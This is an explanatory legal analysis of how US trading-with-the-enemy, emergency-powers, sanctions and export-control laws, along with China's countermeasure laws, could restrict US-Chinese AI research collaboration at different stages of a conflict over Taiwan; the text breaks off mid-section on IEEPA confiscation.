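# How trading-with-the-enemy, sanctions and export-control law could stop US and Chinese AI researchers from working together

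## The laws, the lists and the legal stages of a conflict

Researchers in the United States and China write AI papers together, speak at the same conferences, build on each other's code and sometimes share money or computers. Laws in both countries limit that contact. One of the main American laws is the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) of 1917, which bans unlicensed trade and communication with an enemy in wartime. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. China has its own secrecy and espionage laws and a blacklist of foreign companies. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 authorizes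 countermeasures against those who make or carry out foreign sanctions on China. Decree 835, in force since April 2026, is a set of regulations against foreign laws that the Chinese government considers improperly applied outside the countries that made them.

These laws would matter far more if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Most of the American laws need a legal trigger, usually a formal act by Congress or the President, and fighting alone is not enough. A researcher in Boston could therefore have very different duties in two equally violent wars. American law has four relevant stages: ordinary peace, a declared national emergency, armed hostilities without a declaration of war, and a declared war. The stages are cumulative, so export controls that bind a laboratory in peacetime still bind it in a war.

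### From peace to declared war

In peacetime, most legal limits on joint US-Chinese AI research come from export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires neither an emergency nor a war. BIS can also change the rules quickly. According to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), it can issue such changes as a final rule without prior notice or public comment.

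The second stage, a declared national emergency, is less serious than it sounds, because it gives the President a power but makes nothing illegal until he issues an order that uses it. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 national emergencies that Presidents had declared under IEEPA by January 2024. Of these, 39 were still running, and the oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. One already concerns China. In November 2020, the President used IEEPA for an order against investment in Chinese military companies, according to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2022), which writes and enforces sanctions rules. The United States is therefore already at the emergency stage with China in one narrow field, though most AI researchers have had no reason to notice.

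The next stage is fighting without a declaration of war. Congress has declared war 11 times, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Declarations of War by Congress*. The last was on June 5, 1942, against Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. The United States later fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration, and a war over Taiwan could easily be undeclared too.

A declaration of war automatically triggers many of the President's standby powers over trade, communications and foreign nationals. Congress often authorizes the use of force instead, and the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* finds that such an authorization does not automatically trigger any of these powers. The President could still gain most of them by proclaiming an emergency, so the difference is partly procedural.

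IEEPA contains one power that applies only when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or has been attacked. The President may then confiscate the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines took part in the hostilities or attack, or helped. Confiscation gives the United States ownership of the property, whereas ordinary sanctions only freeze it. President Bush used the power on March 20, 2003, to take Iraqi government funds that were already frozen in American banks.

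Congress could also suspend commercial relations with China by statute, without declaring war. It did this to France during the undeclared naval war of the 1790s, though only until the end of its next session. A similar law today could override the exemptions that now limit the President under IEEPA.

A declared war would trigger the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), which bans unlicensed communication with the enemy as well as trade. It would also trigger the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which lets the President detain or remove citizens of the hostile country who are in the United States, are 14 or older and have not become American citizens. Read literally, the 1798 act covers every Chinese doctoral student in an American AI laboratory. It can also apply without a declaration of war if there is an invasion or "predatory incursion" against US territory.

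It is unclear whether TWEA applies without a formal declaration of war. The Congressional Research Service reads the act as covering "declared or undeclared war", but the act's definitions in the U.S. Code define a war as beginning at the end of the day on which Congress either declares war or declares that a state of war exists. That wording requires some act of Congress, and it seems the better guide. The Congressional Research Service also notes that courts have sometimes read the word "war" in a statute to mean a formally declared war. On this reading, TWEA's bans on trade and communication would not apply in an undeclared war over Taiwan, and IEEPA and the export rules would govern instead.

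### The basic terms of sanctions law

American sanctions mostly bind US persons. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, entities organized under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. An American professor on sabbatical in Beijing is a US person, and so is a Chinese citizen studying at Stanford, for as long as she is in the United States.

The most severe ordinary sanction is blocking. When OFAC blocks a company, it freezes any of the company's property within US jurisdiction. The company still owns the money in its New York account but cannot use it. US persons may not give the company funds, goods or services, or receive any from it. The ban on services is the main problem for researchers, because it could cover a good deal of scientific help.

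A licence is permission to do what a rule otherwise forbids. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, without their having to apply. A specific licence is granted to one applicant for one purpose. OFAC issues licences under sanctions rules and BIS issues them under export controls, so a project covered by both may need a licence from each.

IEEPA, as set out in the U.S. Code, provides for both civil and criminal penalties. The civil penalty can be up to $250,000 (a statutory base that the government adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The civil provision does not mention intent, so a laboratory that pays a consulting fee to a blocked company without checking the name can owe the penalty even if nobody there knew the company was listed. Criminal punishment applies only to a person who acts "willfully", which courts generally take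 to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Most honest researchers are therefore in little danger of prison under these rules, but a university can still face a large penalty for a mistake, which partly explains why its lawyers are nervous.

### Four American lists, and Huawei

A Chinese company described as "sanctioned" or "blacklisted" may be on any of several US government lists. Different departments keep them, and the consequences range from near-total isolation to almost nothing. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company that also does a lot of AI research, is a good test case because press reports disagree about which lists it is on, but the official records settle the question.

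| List | Keeper | What a listing forbids | Is Huawei on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (Specially Designated Nationals) | OFAC, Treasury | Nearly all dealings with US persons; property in US reach is frozen | No, as of January 2026 |
| Entity List | BIS, Commerce | Sending the party specified items under the EAR without a licence | Yes |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | OFAC, Treasury | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities, for US persons | Yes |
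| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon | Nothing directly; other laws bar Pentagon contracts | Yes |

BIS's general rule for the Entity List covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, but does not freeze property. Each entry states which items need a licence, and Huawei's is about as strict as an entry can be. The rule that added Huawei requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse it. This includes ordinary equipment that another Chinese buyer could receive without a licence.

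OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lists Huawei as "Non-SDN", under the programme for Chinese military-industrial companies, with a listing date of June 3, 2021. OFAC (2021) announced the list of these companies that month. The ban that comes with this listing covers securities, such as shares and bonds, which for a privately held company like Huawei mostly means bonds. Huawei is also on the Pentagon's list of June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

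None of the three listings forbids an American professor to write a paper with a Huawei engineer for open publication. Together, however, they bar the professor from buying a Huawei bond, and from shipping the engineer a server without a licence that BIS will probably refuse.

"Non-SDN" sanctions are not necessarily mild. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese firms with ties to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. They include Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan, and the management company and funds of MiraclePlus, the Beijing investor that gave it seed money, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

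OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) puts MiraclePlus's two venture funds on another list, the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, blocks all their property, and prohibits all transactions with them except importing goods. OFAC issued two general licences the same day, one of which lets people wind down existing business with some of the newly blocked firms. A search of OFAC's database would return both Huawei and a MiraclePlus fund as "non-SDN", although a US person may do a great deal with Huawei and almost nothing with the fund. OFAC tells users to check the programme code beside each name, which determines what a match means.

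The section 1260H list causes the opposite confusion, since it sounds more restrictive than it is. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names, whereas an older provision, section 1237, authorized the President to use emergency economic powers and was the basis for the Treasury's securities list. The June 2026 version of the 1260H list has 188 companies, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. They include Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, which all do substantial AI work. Since June 30, 2026, a separate statute has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later.

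The effects can also spread to a company's partners. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), newly listed biotechnology firms can expect to lose federal grants and research funding, and may have trouble with other companies that depend on federal money. University offices also check other lists. UNC Charlotte's *Prohibited Entity Lists* directs researchers to the Pentagon's section 1286 list, which covers institutions.

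Diplomacy, as well as evidence, shapes these lists. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. BIS has likewise suspended a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension lasts until January 10, 2027.

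China has paused measures of its own for about as long. In April 2025 it added 11 American firms to its Unreliable Entity List, barring them from China-related trade and from new investment in China. *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended its suspension of those measures by two months from November 10. Both governments therefore already have written restrictions that they could let take effect in a crisis, well before any fighting began.

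### What researchers exchange

A joint AI project involves several kinds of contact, which the law treats differently. Published papers have the best protection. IEEPA gives the President no authority over the import or export of "information or informational materials" (the information exemption, or Berman Amendment). The EAR do not cover technology or software that arises from research and is intended for publication (the fundamental research exclusion).

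Talks are harder to classify. An open lecture is close to a publication, but a closed seminar on one company's engineering problem is close to consulting, and private advice to a blocked company looks very much like a service. Code that a group posts for everyone to download is mostly outside the EAR. But if a laboratory in Michigan shows unpublished, controlled source code to a Chinese student, it has made a "deemed export", which Commerce treats as an export to China even though the code has not left the United States.

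Payments are the easiest form of contact for a government to stop, because banks can refuse them. IEEPA protects personal communication only where it "does not involve a transfer of anything of value", so a payment can remove that protection, and so, plausibly, can free computing time. Travel is quite safe under IEEPA, which exempts even a visitor's living expenses. Under TWEA, however, carrying a citizen of the enemy country into or out of the United States without a licence would be an offence in a declared war.

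The main laws on the two sides, by trigger and by the contact they reach:

| Law | Trigger | Contact reached |
|---|---|---|
| EAR (US) | None; applies in peacetime | Hardware, unpublished code and technical knowledge |
| IEEPA, blocking (US) | National emergency, plus an order | Money, private advice and other services for blocked parties |
| IEEPA, confiscation (US) | National emergency, plus armed hostilities or an attack | Property of foreigners who took part or helped |
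| TWEA (US) | War declared by Congress, on the act's own wording | Money, trade, travel, and letters or messages to an enemy |
| Alien Enemy Act (US) | Declared war, invasion or predatory incursion, plus a proclamation | Presence of the enemy country's citizens in the US |
| Unreliable Entity List (China) | Listing by the Chinese authorities | Trade and new investment by the listed firm |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Decree 835 (China) | Foreign sanctions, or foreign laws that Beijing judges to overreach | Refusal to deal with a Chinese partner because of those measures |
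| Secrecy and espionage laws (China) | None; apply in peacetime | Data, documents, private exchanges and travel |

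## The Trading with the Enemy Act in a declared war

TWEA would restrict researchers more than any other American law that could apply in a war over Taiwan. A professor in Boston would need the government's permission even to email a co-author in Beijing. Congress passed the act in October 1917, six months after declaring war on Germany. According to Casey and colleagues, it was one of 22 statutes from 1916 and 1917 that let the President take control of private property for the war.

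Congress ended some of its wartime laws in 1921 but kept the Trading with the Enemy Act. According to the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), it did so because a federal official called the Alien Property Custodian still held a large amount of property under the Act. In a declared war with China, US researchers' emails to colleagues there would therefore fall under a law that Congress wrote with telegrams to Germany in mind.

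### Who counts as an enemy

The act's definition of an enemy depends mostly on where people live, and much less on their citizenship. Under section 2, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, an enemy is anyone "of any nationality" who is resident in the territory of a nation with which the United States is at war. People who live in a third country are enemies too if they do business in that territory. The definition also covers the enemy government and its agents, companies incorporated in enemy territory, and other foreign companies that do business there. In a declared war with China, it would sort people and institutions roughly like this:

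| Person or institution | Enemy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen living in Beijing | Yes | Lives in enemy territory |
| Chinese citizen living in Berkeley | No, unless the President proclaims it | Lives in the United States |
| Taiwanese engineer in a part of Taiwan that China occupies | Yes | Occupied territory counts as enemy territory |
| Chinese state university | Yes | Sits in enemy territory, and is probably a government agency |
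| British professor in London who consults for a Shenzhen company | Probably | Does business in enemy territory |
| Singaporean company that does business in Shanghai | Yes | Foreign company doing business in enemy territory |
| American company with a branch office in Shanghai | No | The definition leaves out companies incorporated in the United States |
| The same company's Chinese-incorporated subsidiary | Yes | Incorporated in enemy territory |

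If Chinese forces occupied Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, the rule on occupied territory would make every engineer living there an enemy under American law, even though the United States was fighting on their side.

Chinese citizens in the United States are not enemies under the Act by default, but the President can change that. If he finds that the nation's safety or the success of the war requires it, he can proclaim any group of the enemy nation's citizens to be enemies, wherever they live. Only American citizens are exempt. A proclamation could therefore make it illegal for a university to pay its Chinese doctoral students without a licence. Woodrow Wilson issued five proclamations in 1918 that declared lists of persons and partnerships to be enemies, the last on November 29, 18 days after the armistice.

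Wilson could do that because a ceasefire does not end a war under the act. The war ends when the President proclaims that the two sides have exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty, unless he proclaims an earlier date. A research partnership could remain illegal for years after a ceasefire.

The act's bans also apply to the enemy's allies. If Russia fought alongside China, a co-author in Moscow would be an "ally of enemy". The President may suspend the bans for an ally, but he has no power under the act to suspend them all for the main enemy and would have to grant licences instead.

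### Trade, travel and letters

Congress wrote most of the bans directly into section 3 of the statute. The U.S. Code's ban on trade covers anyone in the United States who knows, or has "reasonable cause to believe", that the other party is an enemy. A professor who avoided finding out where a collaborator lived could still be liable.

Besides buying and selling, "trade" includes paying a debt, transferring any form of property, and any "business or commercial communication". It also includes making or carrying out a contract, so continuing under an old agreement counts as much as signing a new one. A university would be trading with the enemy if it kept paying its share of a joint laboratory in Shanghai, or kept supplying data under an agreement from before the war. Free computing time is less clearly covered, but a cloud account usually comes with a contract, which would probably make it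 trade.

The ban on transport depends instead on citizenship. The Chinese student in Berkeley would not be an enemy, but an airline that knew her nationality would still commit an offence by flying her home without a licence.

For most researchers, the restrictions on communication would matter more. One bars anyone from taking a letter or other "tangible form of communication" into or out of the country, whatever its destination, except through the regular mail. Read literally, this covers a draft paper carried in a suitcase to a conference in Vancouver. The rule exempts people who work for the US government or for any government other than the enemy's or its allies', and the President can exempt others.

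The ban on messages to the enemy has no such exemption for government staff. It forbids anyone to send out of the country a letter, book, plan, picture, telegram, wireless message or "other form of communication" that is meant, directly or indirectly, for an enemy. The ban applies whatever the message is about, so it covers a letter of condolence as well as a chip design. It plainly covers email, and probably also a change to a shared code repository if the sender makes the change so that a co-author in Beijing can download it. To send any of these legally, the sender must first submit the message to the government and get a licence.

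This ban covers only messages that leave the United States, so the professor in Boston could read an email from Beijing about a flaw in a joint experiment but could not answer it. If the email concerned business, even receiving it might count as trade. Open publication is harder to classify. Authors who post a paper publicly know that people in China will read it, but they have not addressed it to anyone there. A prosecutor would have to argue that they intended it for an enemy, which seems implausible for an ordinary paper but less so if its purpose was to pass results to a former partner.

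The ban on ordinary letters goes well beyond the older common law, the rules that judges developed without a statute. Judges agreed that war made trade with the enemy illegal, and some went further. In the Supreme Court case *The Rapid*, Justice Johnson wrote that citizens of warring nations live in "utter occlusion" from one another and meet "only in combat".

Horace Gray narrowed this considerably in *Kershaw v. Kelsey*, an 1868 decision of the highest court in Massachusetts. In February 1864, during the Civil War, a Massachusetts man leased a cotton plantation in Mississippi for $10,000 and paid half the rent in cash. Confederate soldiers drove him away within weeks. The owner raised a crop and delivered it to the tenant's son, and the tenant kept nearly $10,000 in profits. He refused to pay the rest of the rent, arguing that a contract with an enemy was void.

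The court ruled against him. Gray reviewed the English and American cases and found that the sweeping statements came from disputes that had not required them, most of which involved trade across enemy lines. The cases had actually decided that people may not trade with the enemy, put themselves under the enemy's protection, or do anything that tends to increase the enemy's resources. The lease did none of this, because both men were in Mississippi when they made it and it required no money or goods to cross the lines.

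Under Gray's rule, a letter to Beijing about the mathematics of neural networks could be lawful even in wartime. Help with a model that the Chinese army could use might not be, since it would arguably add to the enemy's resources. TWEA bans both. *Kershaw* is a state decision and could not override the federal statute, but it might still matter if TWEA did not apply. Congress never declared war on the Confederacy, yet the court treated the conflict as a war for purposes of contract law. In an undeclared war over Taiwan, judges might turn to cases like this one to decide whether a university still owed money to a Chinese partner.

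### How the bans worked in the Second World War

Section 3 also lets the President censor messages by mail, cable, radio or other means between the United States and any foreign country. It punishes people who use "any code or other device" to hide a message's meaning from the censor, and that wording could today cover encrypted chat.

A President probably can no longer use this clause, because it applies only "during the present war". In a 1917 statute, that phrase most naturally means the First World War. The bans on trade and letters in the same section have no such limit. *Does the President Have Power to Impose Tariffs Using Peacetime Economic Sanctions* (2025), an essay in a Harvard journal, notes that most of the act's provisions expired by their own terms when that war ended.

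Events in 1941 suggest the same. Ten days after declaring war on Japan, Congress passed a statute with a new censorship power. The wartime Office of Censorship cited both this power and section 3 as authority for its rules, so it still saw some use in section 3 but evidently did not want to rely on it alone. A President who wanted to censor messages to China would probably need a new statute too. In a declared war, Congress might well pass one within days.

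The bans on trade and letters, by contrast, were still in effect in March 1942, according to the Treasury, which adapted them to the new war in its General Ruling No. 11. The ruling, included in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's circular to banks, *Executive Order No. 8389, as amended, and Regulations Issued Pursuant Thereto* (1942), prohibited unlicensed "trade or communication with an enemy national". Communication meant any letter, telegram, telephone message or other message "of any nature whatsoever" to or from the enemy. This closed the statute's gap for incoming messages.

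The Treasury also replaced the 1917 definition of an enemy, which had been partly unworkable. During the First World War, it barred Americans from dealing with any Latin American firm that did business in Germany, but they usually had no way of knowing which firms did. The new ruling covered everyone physically in enemy territory, the enemy governments and their agents, and anyone on a published blacklist. It did not cover people in the United States merely for being German or Italian. A modern version would probably use a list too, and OFAC already keeps several.

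The Treasury's definition of enemy territory included Hong Kong and the parts of China, France and the Philippines that enemy forces had occupied. The Philippines were American territory at the time, so it is quite plausible that Washington would apply the same rule to an occupied Taiwan.

General Ruling No. 11 also stopped existing licences from permitting contact with an enemy national unless they expressly referred to the ruling, with a narrow exception for some specific licences. If the Treasury did this again, a researcher relying on a peacetime licence would immediately lose its protection.

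The Act can also reach Americans abroad. Section 3 bans trade only by people in the United States, but section 5(b) gives the President wider powers over anyone subject to American jurisdiction. The Treasury used these powers in a second ruling, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York circulated on March 30, 1942. The ruling barred American citizens and American-controlled firms throughout the Western Hemisphere from doing business with enemy nationals, and the Treasury said it would grant licences "only in exceptional circumstances".

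The government wanted American scientists to keep reading German research, even though they could not write to the people who had done it. The Alien Property Custodian took over German copyrights and licensed American publishers to reprint German scientific journals and reference books. The chapter of the U.S. Code that contains TWEA still has a section on such copyrights, which covers the rights of licensees and the government's own right to reproduce the works. The government could do the same with Chinese AI papers, though it would hardly need to, since so many are free online. Reprinting would not help American and Chinese researchers write papers together.

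### Why the information exemption may not help

The information exemption that limits the President under IEEPA also appears in section 5 of TWEA, where Congress added it in 1988. On a close reading, the TWEA exemption may not protect research papers in a declared war.

The exemption, as the U.S. Code prints it, limits the authority granted to the President "by this section", meaning section 5. Congress itself imposed the bans on trade and messages in section 3, and they do not depend on any presidential authority. Limiting the President's authority therefore does not lift them.

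The drafting history supports this reading. The 1988 version limited only the authority in "this subsection", and in 1994 Congress extended the limit to all of section 5, but not to the whole act. Howard Berman, the congressman the exemption is named after, had proposed a much broader exemption in the *Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1993*, which would have protected telephone conversations and transactions incident to the "activities of scholars". But even that bill changed only section 5(b) of TWEA and left section 3 alone.

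There is a good argument against reading section 3 as a separate ban on sending a book to the enemy. Since 1977, the President has been able to start using section 5(b) only in wartime, and on this reading the exemption in section 5 would do very little then. Courts do not like to read a clause in a way that leaves it almost useless. But the exemption had other uses. Some embargoes from before 1977, notably the one on Cuba, were still running under section 5(b), and Congress expressly applied the exemption to them. In wartime, the exemption would also still protect imports of publications, and exports to neutral countries. Congress probably had the old embargoes in mind and gave little thought to section 3.

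Courts have not had to settle the question, because Congress has not declared war since the exemption was created. The closest judicial comment is in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990), in which a federal court in New York described the 1988 amendment as exempting certain transactions "from the reach of the TWEA". The remark is weak evidence for either side, because its wording suggests an exemption from the whole act, but the court went on to describe the exemption as a limit on the President's authority under section 5, and the case concerned the rules on Cuba. The literal reading seems more likely to be right, and it would be unwise for a researcher to risk prison by relying on the other one.

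Much could depend on how the Treasury wrote its wartime rules. In 1942, General Ruling No. 11 licensed everything that section 3's trade ban covered, unless the government had also prohibited it under section 5(b). If the Treasury did the same today, the exemption would regain much of its force. The President could not use section 5(b) to prohibit the export of a journal, so the standing licence would allow an American publisher to sell it to a library in Beijing. The 1942 ruling did not lift the separate ban on messages, which people needed permission from the Office of Censorship to send. Private letters and emails would therefore remain illegal without a separate licence, unless a court found that the ban violated the First Amendment.

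### Penalties

A person who wilfully breaks any provision of the act faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both, according to the U.S. Code. Congress doubled the maximum prison term in 2010. After a conviction the government may also take property involved in the offence, which for an AI laboratory could mean its computers. Since 2024 prosecutors have had ten years to bring charges, so a researcher could face trial years after a war ended.

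The Treasury can impose the civil penalty for violating a licence, order, rule or regulation, but the clause does not mention the act's own bans. A professor who answered an email from Beijing in the first days of a war, without knowing that this was illegal, would probably not be guilty of a crime, because she had not acted wilfully. She might not owe a civil penalty either. Once the Treasury issued something like General Ruling No. 11, however, even an innocent mistake could bring a civil penalty, because it would break a rule.

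The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $50,000, but the government adjusts the figure for inflation. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* puts it at $111,308 from January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports that the figure did not rise for 2026 because a government shutdown interrupted the inflation data. The Treasury must offer a hearing before it imposes the penalty.

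In 1992 Congress barred civil penalties under TWEA for "news gathering, research", and the transmission of information. It also protected clearly defined educational activities of limited size. Congress removed both protections in 1996, in a law that tightened the embargo on Cuba. That repeal makes it harder to argue today that Congress never meant TWEA to punish scholars.

If the President has reasonable cause to believe that someone is about to violate section 3, he can also order a delay of up to 90 days while he investigates. That would be long enough to stop a conference talk or a transfer of data.

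### The embargo on China and the meaning of "time of war"

Section 5(b) originally gave the President power over foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks during a financial panic. Congress approved this afterwards and extended the power to any national emergency the President declared. The bill went from introduction to signature in eight hours and, according to the House committee's report, was not in print when Congress passed it.

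This hurried change later made a long embargo on China possible. In December 1950 Chinese and American troops were fighting each other in Korea, but Congress had not declared war. Harry Truman proclaimed a national emergency, and under it the Treasury prohibited all transactions with China except by licence. The embargo covered Chinese publications, and in 1968 a federal appeals court upheld the licence requirement for importing them (*Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs*). The information exemption would now prevent the President from making such a rule under section 5(b).

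The embargo lasted until May 8, 1971, when the Treasury licensed most new transactions with China but kept older Chinese assets frozen. It had begun during a war between the two countries and continued long after the fighting ended, for more than 20 years in all, although Congress never declared war.

By 1977 the House Committee on International Relations had concluded that section 5(b) was "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". Presidents had used it to control consumer credit and foreign investment, and the government had cited it in court to defend a surcharge on imports. Presidents could use an emergency declared for one purpose to justify unrelated measures. In *Public Law 95-223* (1977), Congress removed the words about national emergencies, which left section 5(b) available only "during the time of war". The same law created IEEPA, with somewhat narrower powers for other crises.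 Existing embargoes could continue if the President renewed them each year. George W. Bush ended the one on North Korea in 2008.

Congress did not define "the time of war", but the committee's report describes the purpose as keeping section 5(b) for "time of war declared by Congress". In *War Tariffs*, Claussen and Meyer (2026) also read TWEA as expressly requiring a declaration by Congress. Both count against the Congressional Research Service's broader reading that an actual state of war is enough.

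Another law suspends time limits for prosecuting certain crimes when the United States "is at war". A court held that the Gulf War of 1990–91 did not count because Congress had authorized the war but not declared it. Congress amended that law in 2008 to include authorizations of force, but it has never made a similar change to TWEA, which suggests that an authorization alone would not be enough. Military courts have sometimes counted undeclared hostilities as a "time of war" for offences by soldiers, but a court would have less reason to do so under TWEA, which makes it a crime for civilians to write letters.

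Recent Presidents have behaved as if TWEA were unavailable in undeclared wars. George W. Bush used IEEPA to confiscate Iraqi funds in 2003, although Congress had authorized the war five months earlier. In April 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on countries that supply weapons to Iran. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the United States was "in a state of conflict" and argued that IEEPA was the right law for the tariffs. The Supreme Court had ruled in February that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so the administration had a strong reason to mention TWEA if it believed it could use it.

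The legal scholar Prakash (2012), however, argues that Congress declares war whenever it authorizes one, whether or not it uses the words "declare war". By that standard, every war that Congress approved in the half century before he wrote was declared, including Vietnam and Iraq. If a court applied the theory to TWEA, a resolution authorizing force to defend Taiwan would trigger all the bans in section 3, and an ordinary email to Beijing could become a crime without anyone in Congress intending it. Courts seem unlikely to apply the theory in a criminal case, where they usually resolve real doubts in favour of the defendant.

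## Emergency powers and blocking sanctions without a declaration of war

If the United States fought China without declaring war, the President would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He could do so without Congress's permission and before any fighting began. The effect on AI researchers would depend mostly on the sanctions he chose, which could range from blocking one laboratory to banning nearly all services to China.

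### How the government builds a sanctions programme

The President must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. An attack on Taiwan would almost certainly qualify. The President then issues an executive order that sets out who is subject to sanctions and puts the Treasury in charge of administering them. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, adds people and organisations that meet the order's criteria to the sanctions list. It also writes regulations that define the terms and usually contain some general licences.

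The order binds people as soon as it takes effect, but the regulations often come months later, so a university might face a very broad ban with few definitions in the first weeks of a crisis.

Congress has little control over this process. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" and to report when he uses the powers and every six months after that, but he does not need its approval. To end an emergency against his wishes, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which he can veto. IEEPA emergencies often last nearly a decade, according to Casey and colleagues, and before 2023 Congress had never tried to end one.

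IEEPA also lets the President demand records of any transaction it covers, including letters and contracts. OFAC could therefore require a professor to hand over emails about a joint project with a blocked laboratory, even if those emails were legal.

### What a blocking order forbids

IEEPA's blocking power covers any property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts, patents, copyrights and services. If an American university and a blocked Chinese laboratory co-owned a patent, the university could not sell or license it without OFAC's permission.

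The ban covers what Americans receive as well as what they give, so accepting free time on a blocked laboratory's computers could violate it even if no money left the United States. A university that received a payment from the laboratory could neither spend it nor return it. The university would have to put the money in a frozen account and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

The Chinese partner might then sue for breach of contract. IEEPA protects people from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with it, which should defeat such a claim in an American court, but it would not bind a Chinese court.

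Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a block also covers an unlisted company if blocked parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked firm owned 30 percent of a start-up in Hangzhou and another owned 20 percent, Americans could not deal with the start-up. The rule also applies along a chain of ownership. If a blocked firm owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the block covers the third company too, although the first firm's economic share in it is only a quarter.

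The rule is based on ownership, not control, so a company is not blocked just because a blocked person runs it. Americans must still avoid dealing with that person, however. For example, it would be risky to sign a contract that they had signed for the company.

### Three designs for sanctions on China

The United States already uses IEEPA against China by listing named companies and laboratories, and this approach would do the least damage to research. If OFAC blocked a few AI companies, Americans could still work with everyone else. The main difficulty would be checking people's affiliations, since many Chinese professors also work with companies.

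OFAC can also list universities. It has blocked Malek Ashtar University in Iran, which has close ties to the country's military. Obvious Chinese candidates would be Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which do a lot of defence research and are already on the Entity List.

An order blocking the whole Government of China could cover most leading Chinese universities, because they are public, depending on how it defined "government". The United States has used very broad definitions before. OFAC's Iran regulations cover the state, any "political subdivision, agency, or instrumentality" of it, anyone it owns or controls, directly or indirectly, and anyone else to the extent that they act on its behalf. The 2019 order that blocked the Government of Venezuela used nearly the same words.

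Tsinghua University, one of China's best for AI, would probably fall under either definition. It is a public institution under the Ministry of Education, and the central Party leadership appoints its president and Party secretary. Tsinghua would gain little by arguing that it is a separate legal person that makes its own academic decisions, because a government can control an entity that is legally separate from it.

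OFAC's licences support this reading. Its licence for publishing with Iran excludes dealings with the Iranian government, but says that for this purpose the government does not include academic and research institutions. OFAC would hardly have needed to say so if universities fell outside the definition anyway. In Venezuela, it licensed dealings with state employees who provided education there, including at universities, which suggests that a professor at a public university may count as part of the government. OFAC could issue similar licences for China, but until it did, a joint laboratory with Tsinghua would be very risky.

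Private institutions are harder to classify. Westlake University in Hangzhou is private but has government support, and the Chinese state holds a 1 percent stake and a board seat in one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries. The 50 percent rule would not cover ByteDance on that basis, but a definition that includes everyone the government "controls" might, and a university's lawyers would have to guess whether it did.

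Under a government-wide block, American universities would also need a licence to accept money from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government agency that pays for many of the country's doctoral students abroad. They would need one even for students already halfway through their degrees.

The Iranian and North Korean sanctions programmes prohibit Americans from supplying almost any goods, technology or services to anyone in those countries, public or private. The programmer Virgil Griffith went to prison after he gave a talk at a conference in North Korea. A similar ban on China would stop an American from advising a private start-up in Shanghai, whoever owned it, or an unpaid volunteer in Chengdu.

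IEEPA's exemptions for information and personal communication would limit all three designs. The table shows what the sanctions alone would do, before any licences.

| Contact | Named companies and laboratories | Government of China | Country-wide services ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published Chinese papers | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Advising a private start-up in Shanghai | Legal unless it is listed or the 50 percent rule covers it | Legal unless the state owns or controls it | Illegal |
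| Running a joint laboratory with Tsinghua | Legal unless Tsinghua is listed | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| Accepting money from the China Scholarship Council | Legal unless the council is listed | Illegal | Uncertain |

### Confiscation once fighting begins

IEEPA lets the president confiscate property without a declaration of war, but a Chinese attack on Taiwan alone would not trigger this power if American forces stayed out. Congress added the power in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks.

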